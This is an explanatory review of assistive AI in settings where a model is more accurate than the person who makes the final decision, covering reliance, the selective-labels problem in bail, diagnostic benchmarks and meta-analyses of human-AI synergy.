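# Assistive AI that is more accurate than the people who make the final decision

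## How does assistive AI differ from automation and collaboration?

In assistive AI, a model gives a prediction, recommendation or explanation on each case and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist may see a diagnostic model's suggestion while reading a scan, or a judge may see a risk score before deciding on bail. In some of these tasks, the model alone would be right more often than the person who receives its advice.

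Spotting fake hotel reviews is one such task. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to say which of 20 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine. Half of the reviews they drew from came from TripAdvisor, and the other half were written for pay by people who had never stayed at the hotels. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. A simple model that adds up weights for individual words was right on 87% of reviews it had not seen in training. When workers saw the model's answer and a note that it was about 87% accurate, their accuracy rose to 74.6%, still about 12 points lower than if they had copied the model every time.

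Assistance differs from automation and from collaboration in who decides each case, what the person contributes and what counts as success.

| Arrangement | Who decides each case | What the person contributes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | No person; the model's output is the decision | Training data, rules or feedback, but no judgment on the case itself | The model's own accuracy |
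| Assistive AI | A person, every time | A judgment made with the model's output in view | The accuracy of the person's final decisions, compared with the person alone and the model alone |
| Collaborative setting | Person or model, depending on the case or subtask, or a rule that combines their judgments | A share of the cases or subtasks, or one of the judgments that the rule combines | The result of the whole process, often including how much work the model takes over |

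People provide input to automated, assistive and collaborative systems alike, so human input alone doesn't distinguish them. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) distinguish automation from assistance by who is in control. Viewers of a video site may correct bad recommendations, and the model takes the corrections into account, but it still picks the next video. A physician who is about to prescribe oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury may get a warning from a model, but she decides whether to change the prescription or keep it because the patient is in acute pain. Evaluators can judge much of the video site's performance by measuring the model's accuracy, but accuracy is a much less complete measure in the clinic, where the physician may ignore good warnings or follow bad ones.

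Collaboration in the strict sense divides the work between people and AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people write keyword rules to identify the online comments on which a toxicity model seemed trustworthy. Once deployed, such a model acts only on comments that match the rules, and the rest can go to manual review. This is useful when there are far too many comments for people to read. Studies of assistance usually measure the accuracy of individual decisions, but Lai and colleagues measured precision (the share of comments flagged as toxic that really are) and coverage (how much of the toxic material the model catches). An algorithm can also control how the work is divided. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) contrasts assistance with systems in which an algorithm makes a sequence of decisions and defers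 some of them to people.

### From full human agency to full automation

Assistance comes in degrees, and Lai and Tan's experiment covers a range from full human agency to full automation. With full human agency, participants read only the review. At the next step, shading marks the ten words that count most in the model's calculation but doesn't show which answer each word supports. Accuracy with this kind of explanation was 57.6%. It rose to 61.9% when participants saw the model's answer, and to 74.6% when participants also saw a statement of the model's accuracy. Under full automation, the model's answer is the final decision.

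The model's influence grows along this range. Participants agreed with the model on 64.4% of reviews when they saw only its answer, and on 79.6% when they also saw the statement of its accuracy. Lai and Tan describe a trade-off between human performance and human agency, but this trade-off depends on how much more accurate the model is than people. When the model is 87% accurate and people are near chance, nearly anything that makes people agree with the model will raise their accuracy, but the same influence would do harm if the model were less accurate than they were.

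*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises an older and finer scale that engineers use for the same thing, which has ten levels. At level one the human makes and carries out all decisions, and at level ten the computer acts on its own and informs the human only if it decides to.

In practice the border between assistance and automation is blurry, because a person can hold the authority to decide and hardly use it. Natarajan and colleagues give a list of example tasks, and fraud detection, where a model flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them, falls under automation. Choosing a treatment plan from candidates that a model proposes falls on the human-controlled side. At first sight the fraud case looks misfiled, since a person does confirm each flag. But if nobody looks at the unflagged transactions, the model has in effect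 settled all of those, and they are usually the great majority. A reviewer who confirms whatever comes up has handed over the flagged ones as well. (A low rate of overrides does not prove that this has happened. The reviewer may have checked each case properly and agreed.)

The timing of a suggestion matters as well as its content. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that what human oversight amounts to depends on whether the system offers its suggestion before or after the person has formed a view, and whether it does so unasked or only on request. Because of these choices, two hospitals could install the same model and give doctors the same formal authority, yet be at quite different points on the range.

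### "Collaboration" as a loose word

Authors use different names for these arrangements. Natarajan and colleagues use "collaborate" for assistance, where the human decides and the AI supports. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) uses "team" for a judge and the model that makes recommendations to the judge. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use "human-AI team" for the human who is responsible for a prediction made with AI help. *SCAN* (2026) separates augmentation from collaboration, but in its version of collaboration the person still controls the goals, the evaluation criteria and the final endorsement.

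Reviews of the field suggest that most of what is called human-AI collaboration is advice-giving. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions and found that simple patterns of interaction dominated, with no common vocabulary for describing them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to person and machine in advance. Headlines about whether "human-AI collaboration" works are therefore nearly always about assistance.

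### Augmentation, synergy and reliance

Assistance can succeed by either of two standards, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Augmentation means that the assisted person is more accurate than the unassisted person. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the assisted person is more accurate than both the unassisted person and the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues write the condition for synergy in terms of error:

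$$L_{\text{assisted}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{model}})$$

where each $L$ measures the error made on the same set of cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each from a single line of experiments. In another test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In classifying bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "impairment" for assistance that makes a person's decisions worse, and so fails by both standards.

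Which standard to apply depends on the alternatives. If an organisation is free to use the model alone, augmentation is a weak achievement, because the assisted person's 69% is below the model's 73%. If a person has to decide, the relevant result is the improvement from 55% to 69%. Law and accountability are the usual reasons for leaving the decision with a person. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, ruled that judges may not use a score from COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, to determine the severity of a sentence. Ferrario and colleagues point out that synergy is purely relative, so a poor judge and a poor model can achieve it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone.

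When a person assisted by a model is less accurate than the model alone, the gap comes from how the person uses its advice. Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong, as when a worker accepts the label "genuine" on a fake review. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when the worker overrules a correct "fake" label because the review sounds sincere.

In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw the accuracy statement followed 81.1% of the model's correct answers and 69.8% of its incorrect ones. The model was right in 87% of cases, so rejecting 18.9% of its correct answers lowered participants' accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Rejecting 30.2% of its incorrect answers, which made up the other 13% of cases, raised their accuracy by about 4 points. Together, these overrides account for the drop from the model's 87% to the roughly 75% that participants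 achieved. Participants could tell good advice from bad to a small degree, but not nearly well enough to make up for the correct answers they rejected.

So minimising over-reliance does not necessarily maximise accuracy. A participant who copied every answer would have followed all the model's mistakes and still scored 87%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) does not call this behaviour appropriate, because the person is merely complying with the system. It keeps the term for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That ability is reasonable to want from someone who is there to catch errors, but it is different from getting the best score, and a study that reports only one of them can mislead readers about the other.

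Automation bias and algorithm aversion are human tendencies that help produce over-reliance and under-reliance, which are outcomes in particular cases.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. It includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt came, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and errors of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes errors of commission in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The experimenters made the first ten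 suggestions correct to build credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop is better evidence of how strong automation bias can be than of how strong it is in an ordinary clinic.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when the algorithm outperforms people. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) traces the finding to work by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. A moderator shows algorithm aversion if they see a model miss one obvious fake and ignore the model from then on, even though its record is better than theirs. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often reject algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate and pay for rejecting it, and experts in a field tend to be more averse than others. The same literature also documents algorithm appreciation, in which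 people follow identical advice more readily when they think it came from an algorithm rather than a human. Which tendency people show depends heavily on the setting.

### Meehl and the clinical-versus-statistical tradition

Psychologists were arguing about experts' reluctance to use more accurate formulas long before machine learning. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison between formulas and experts back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at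 predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, generalized such comparisons by asking whether an expert or a fixed formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. He found about 20 studies. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them, according to a later count by Grove and Meehl that corrected one study the book had scored for the clinicians.

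Later reviews confirmed this on a much larger scale. Grove and Meehl report a meta-analysis of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study for one side only if the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%. That margin is modest, but the expert seldom won, and Grove and Meehl add that a tie favours the formula in practice because it is generally cheaper.

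Practitioners often replied that they used both methods, so there was nothing to argue about. Grove and Meehl thought this avoided the question, because someone still has to combine the facts about a particular patient or parolee into one prediction, by one procedure or another. Assistive AI is a modern form of "using both" in which the person does the combining.

The best reason for settling it that way also goes back to Meehl. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would discard the formula's prediction. In a broken-leg case, the person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, and the model's average accuracy doesn't make it right about that case. It is less clear how much such cases help in practice. Clinicians did better than the formula in only eight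 of the 136 studies, even though they had all the formula's information and more in most of the 136.

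## When is a model really more accurate than people?

A model has an algorithmic advantage on a given task and set of cases when it is right more often on its own than people are without its help. Testing for this advantage involves giving the model and the people the same cases and counting the right answers. The tester has to choose the cases and the people and decide which answers count as right, and each of these choices can create an advantage or hide one.

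### Where the correct answers come from

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of task for a model. In an emulating task, the correct answers come from human judgment. For example, people write down what is in photographs, and the model learns to give the same answers. In a discovering task, the correct answers come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail, or whether the writer of a hotel review stayed at the hotel.

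A model can't be shown to be more accurate than its labellers as a group on an emulating task, because every disagreement with them counts as the model's mistake. According to Lai and colleagues, when a model does beat people on such a task, researchers usually take it as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the quirks of one dataset. Still, if the correct label is the majority vote of five people, their individual lapses mostly cancel out, and a model that has learned the majority's habits may match the vote more often than any one of the five. That consistency can be useful, but the model's answers add nothing that the five people together didn't know.

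Errors in the answer key set a similar limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors in their official answers. Someone who knew the right answer to every question would score roughly 93.5%. A model that scored higher would probably be reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

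In discovering tasks, human judgment does not limit a model's accuracy in this way. In the fake-review task, the word "Chicago" is strong evidence that a review is fake, because people imagining a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there mention more specific places. Few readers would think of this, but a model can learn it by counting words in 1,280 training reviews. Readers could not have supplied the correct answers either, since they do little better than guess.

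A model trained on mammograms labelled by a panel of radiologists learns to read them as the panel does. If the labels instead record which women were diagnosed with cancer within two years, the model might learn signs that the whole panel misses. So a claim that a model reads scans better than radiologists is hard to judge without knowing where the labels came from.

Lai and colleagues add that the two kinds of task are ends of a continuum, because a model that emulates experts can lead to discoveries for novices. A model trained on senior dermatologists' labels can't outperform them when those labels are the standard, but it may detect patterns that a trainee has never noticed. Whether a model is more accurate than people therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

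### How a comparison can mislead

People and models often work from different information, but *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gave doctors and a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO access to the same facts about each patient. It tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and doctors on the 56 most recent of them. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate language model with the full case file supplied the results.

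However, the doctors had to work without search engines, language models or other online sources, because the original cases were on the web and a search could have turned up the answers. This was a sensible precaution, but it took away tools that doctors use every day, while the model kept whatever medical literature it had absorbed in training. In the version of the test that Microsoft published in October 2026, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system therefore looks almost four times as accurate as doctors without references, but only a little more than twice as accurate as doctors who have them.

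A model can also gain an edge by ordering more tests. In the 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 model alone got 78.6% of the cases right, but it ordered so many tests that the average case cost $7,850, against $2,963 for the doctors. MAI-DxO has a model such as o3 play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. With a budget, it got 79.9% right at about $2,400 a case, so heavier spending on tests doesn't explain its lead over the doctors.

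The choice of people matters at least as much. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience, of whom 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They were not specialists in the rare diseases that fill these cases, and in practice they might have referred many of the patients to someone who was. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on the decision. For a remote clinic with one general practitioner, the right comparison is the single doctor, but a teaching hospital should want to know about the team. Averages also hide how much doctors differ. These doctors got 19.9% of cases right on average, and the best of them got 41%.

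Time and effort can also change the result. The doctors in Microsoft's study spent about 12 minutes on each case and had instructions to complete as many as possible. Margondai and colleagues describe another example from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans scored about twice as high as the agents. An experimenter who had tried only one of these time limits would have found a clear winner, but which one would have depended on the limit. Those agents are now old, and today's would do better on long tasks.

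Test cases usually come from the same collection as the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. The researchers trained the fake-review models on 80% of a set of 1,600 reviews and tested them on the remaining 20%. Both parts covered the same 20 Chicago hotels and contained fakes by the same pool of paid writers. A simple model was right 86.3% of the time on the test reviews, and a more complex one 90.9%. But the word "Chicago" would be little help in judging reviews of Boston hotels, and a hotel owner who invents praise may write quite differently from a stranger paid to imagine a visit. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a constrained case of deception. On other reviews, the model's accuracy could fall closer to that of people, who were already guessing at chance on the Chicago ones.

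Sometimes the test cases were in the model's training data. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, models can often name the file that contains a bug from the description alone. Margondai and colleagues note that models do this far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. This difference suggests memorization. Microsoft guarded against this by holding back the 56 most recent medical cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the older ones.

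Written cases also leave out much of what makes practice hard. Whoever writes up a patient has already decided which findings are worth recording. Microsoft's step-by-step format partly addresses this, since both the doctors and the system had to work out what to ask. If they requested a test that the original article didn't mention, the language model holding the file made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that they were on the wrong track. But none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the evaluation couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. Such false positives are a large part of what general practitioners need to avoid.

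An overall average can hide groups of cases in which people do better, as Burgess's psychiatrists did in predicting success on parole. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 85%. The doctors could still be right 95% of the time, and the model only 60%, on the tenth of patients with some unusual condition. The model would need to score just over 93% on everyone else to keep its average, and readers who saw only the two averages would not know that the doctors did better on this group.

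Finally, the test may measure something other than what people want. Patients want to get better, and a correct diagnosis is only a step towards that. Nori and colleagues partly addressed this by counting a diagnosis as correct if any remaining error would leave treatment largely unchanged. The grader was o3, the same model that powered the best version of MAI-DxO, which might have biased the grading. But doctors who regraded 112 of the diagnoses disagreed with o3's grades on only five, and they thought four of those five grades were too strict. In criminal justice the problem is harder to fix. A model that predicts arrests is predicting police activity as well as crime, and it can predict police activity very accurately but crime less accurately.

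### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail belongs at the discovering end of the continuum, because what matters is what the defendant later does. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Court records later show whether each released defendant came back to court, but they can't show whether jailed defendants would have. A diagnostic quiz doesn't have this difficulty, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. The human decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see.

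Suppose a judge jailed a man whom the model would have released. Nobody can say whether the model was wrong. A tempting solution is to find released defendants of the same age with the same charge and criminal record, and to assume that he would have behaved as they did. But the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. If judges use such information well, jailed defendants are riskier than released ones who look identical on paper:

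$$P(\text{misses court} \mid x, \text{jailed}) > P(\text{misses court} \mid x, \text{released})$$

A model trained only on released defendants would underestimate the risk of defendants whom judges held for good reasons that aren't in the records. Anyone who used the same records to estimate what those defendants would have done if released would then wrongly credit the model with an improvement for releasing them. These are broken-leg cases, and we can't identify them from the data.

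In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem. They studied about 760,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released roughly three-quarters of the defendants. Some judges were far more lenient than others, but cases went largely to whoever was on duty, so lenient and strict judges in the same court saw similar mixes of defendants.

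The method, known as contraction, compares a model with a judge without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Suppose also that the model could jail the ten people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. That would leave 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released, and the records show who in each group missed court. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model chose its extra ten better than the strict judge did.

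By this test, the model did better than the stricter judges. Some of the evidence didn't depend on this comparison. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated releasing defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. This policy would have cut missed court appearances by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more missed appearances. These widely quoted figures are less certain than the contraction result because they require an estimate of how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

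Contraction can test whether the model would make better choices about which additional defendants to jail, but not whether it would be safe to release people whom even the most lenient judges jail. The ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout the test, so the model benefits from whatever that judge noticed about them.

The judges might also have had goals other than the one the model was predicting. New York law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, which the model predicted, but a judge may also worry about violence or about sending more Black defendants to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. Their simulated policy could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This makes it harder to defend the judges' choices as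 a sensible trade between goals, although no dataset covers everything a judge might reasonably care about.

Selective labels occur wherever a decision determines which outcomes are observed. A bank sees repayment only from the applicants it lends to, and a collection of biopsied moles contains only moles that someone found suspicious. In such settings, a reported advantage for the model over people deserves little trust unless the researchers explain how they handled the missing outcomes.

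### Where the advantage stands in 2026

Medicine has the most detailed recent comparisons of models alone with people alone. Microsoft published results for its MAI-DxO system in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It got 83% of these right. A newer and perhaps more useful result comes from a second set of cases, more typical of an emergency department, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, EconoTimes reports. The 2025 paper didn't establish whether the system's lead would hold outside rare and puzzling diseases. It held on these more typical cases, though the 33-point lead was smaller than the one on the complex cases.

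These were still simulations, with no specialist teams for comparison, and they did not measure whether any patient would have fared better. Microsoft was also testing its own product. Margondai and colleagues give less weight to comparisons run by a system's maker, including the 2025 version of this one. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

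Another *Science* study, from the spring of 2026, included real emergency department cases. OpenAI's o1 model, given patients' profiles and histories, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the gap may well be larger with current models. The epocrates summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), suggests that such models may be most useful as a second opinion early in care, when little information is available.

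The evidence that models are more accurate than people is weaker for skin lesions. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. The study included 652 physicians and 1,117 standardized cases, each with the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a magnified image. The researchers deliberately kept rare lesions and images of uneven quality, which earlier studies had often left out. They tested an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a newer, more general model for skin images. The task was to assign each lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories.

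| Who or what made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience with magnified images | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with magnified images, photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with magnified images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The best model beat the beginners by 13 points but lost to the most experienced physicians by two, so the result depends on which physicians the researchers recruit. The version of PanDerm that had more information about each patient was less accurate than the version given only the magnified images, so giving a model the same information as physicians doesn't necessarily help it.

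The ranking changes again if the question is only whether a lesion is malignant. The image-only model had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions flagged, and specificity, the share of benign lesions cleared. The model's specificity was 94% and the physicians' was 65%, which implies that the model flagged about 70% of the malignant lesions and the average physician about 65%. Most of the model's lead came from raising fewer false alarms. Expert dermatologists caught the largest share of cancers, so a patient who fears a missed melanoma more than an unnecessary biopsy might reasonably prefer an expert.

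Outside medicine, models most clearly outperform people on problems with definite answers. In 2025, a Google model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within the time allowed to humans. Margondai and colleagues put particular trust in this contest because its problems are new each year and its organisers certified the 2025 result. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned full marks. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks.

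Models have also overtaken the average person on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, and the leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed the test among the more durable human advantages. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. However, essentially every puzzle in the set is solvable by at least one person, so the model has not beaten the best that people can do.

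Professional work is harder to score. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the expert in just under half of the tasks, though they didn't always agree. Newer models will have changed that figure. GDPval is towards the emulating end because it uses the professionals' judgement as the standard for correctness. If a model wrote a legal brief that was sounder in ways the graders couldn't recognise, it would get no credit for the improvement.

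## What happens to accuracy when people have the last word?

People who get advice from a more accurate model usually decide better than they would alone, but worse than the model would alone. The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Their search found 5,126 papers, and they kept 74, which described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments had several conditions, so together they produced 370 effect sizes (measured differences in performance).

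### The three-way comparison

Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the model did alone, and how well people did with the model. They measured augmentation by comparing assisted people with people alone, and synergy by comparing assisted people with whichever did better alone, the people or the model. In the fake-review experiment, for example, assistance raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the model alone reached 73%.

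Other experiments counted errors or rated the quality of a piece of work, and it makes no sense to average those results with percentages. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every difference to Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations:

$$g = J \times \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of participants, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups (roughly, how far a typical participant's score is from the group's average). The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If the standard deviation in the fake-review experiment were 20 points, the 14-point gain would give a g of about 0.7. If it were 10 points, the same gain would give a g of about 1.4. So we can't work out from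 g how many more cases people got right unless we also know how much their scores varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Assisted people did better than unassisted people (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 74% of unassisted people. But assisted people did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score a little over two points lower.

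### Who is stronger alone

The average loss is small because gains in some experiments partly offset larger losses in others. In experiments where people alone outperformed the model alone, assisted people did better than either, beating unassisted people by 0.46. Where the model was stronger, assisted people beat unassisted people by 0.74 but fell short of the model by 0.54. By a rough calculation, help from a stronger model closed a little more than half the gap between people and the model.

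The bird-image experiment, in which accuracy rose from 81% for people alone to 90% with the model, is an example of the other case. It used the same interface and participant pool as the fake-review experiment, and its model was also 73% accurate, but people were much better at classifying birds than at spotting fake reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the model. Someone who knows birds can see that the model has the wrong species, while someone who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for deciding whether to override it. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. The gains at least show that people don't simply average their own judgment with the model's, since an average can't be better than both.

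The standard for synergy is a little harsh, because it compares assisted people with whichever turned out to score higher alone, the person or the model. If the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in a particular experiment, and this raises the score that assisted people have to beat. An organisation, by contrast, has to choose between person and model before it sees the results. These points matter most when the two are close, so they can't explain much of the loss when the model is far ahead.

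The results also depended on the kind of task. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most diagnosis and prediction tasks where assistive AI is used. On these tasks, assisted people did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. The second estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

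### Newer models and missing studies

Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and many used simple classifiers, as Margondai and colleagues point out. People might get more out of a model that can discuss a case with them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, ran a new meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one. By 26 October 2026 it included 420 papers, and the results were much the same. Assisted people beat unassisted people by 0.53, but did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

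The loss looks larger than in the first meta-analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, and removing outlying experiments reduces it to 0.20. The estimate of the loss is also based on far fewer experiments than the estimate of the gain, because only 54 of roughly 450 measured how well the AI did alone. The others can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the AI alone would have done better than people using it.

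AI agents did nearly all the work of this second meta-analysis, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are encouraging but small. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so its results probably reflect the models of 2023 to 2025 more than the newest ones.

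If journals prefer experiments in which people and AI together beat both alone, publication bias will make the average result in a meta-analysis too favourable to assistance. Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss, so this bias would mean that the true loss is larger. Publication bias is more of a concern for the gain over unassisted people. In the 2026 analysis, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. But a standard estimate of the number of missing studies was zero, so it isn't clear how much the gain is overstated, if at all.

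A harder problem is that the experiments differ so much. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between experiments rather than from chance in who took part. The average result is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or court.

The experiments might also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that gave this feedback. People can hardly learn when a model is unreliable if they never find out when it was wrong. However, many professionals don't get this feedback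 either. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, and an emergency doctor may not hear what a patient turned out to have.

Some people who work with a language model outperform the model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. GPT-4o alone was much better than a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference was much smaller when people used them. Both models date from 2024, and people would have fewer mistakes to correct if they used a more accurate model.

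### An experiment on lie detection

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 participants read short accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half of the accounts were truthful and half contained lies. Each came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI, on a scale from −50 (confident that it was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true). Participants then gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The experimenters had made up the AI verdicts so that 89% were right for one group and 54% for the other.

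Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The accurate model scored 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. The inaccurate model scored 0.54 and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' overrides therefore made performance much worse when the model was good and didn't clearly improve it when the model was poor.

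The participants mainly resisted the accurate model when it classified an account as a lie, moving its rating towards "true" by an average of 17 points on the 100-point scale. When it classified an account as true, they moved the rating towards "lie" by only about 3 points. They made larger changes when the model was more confident that an account was a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

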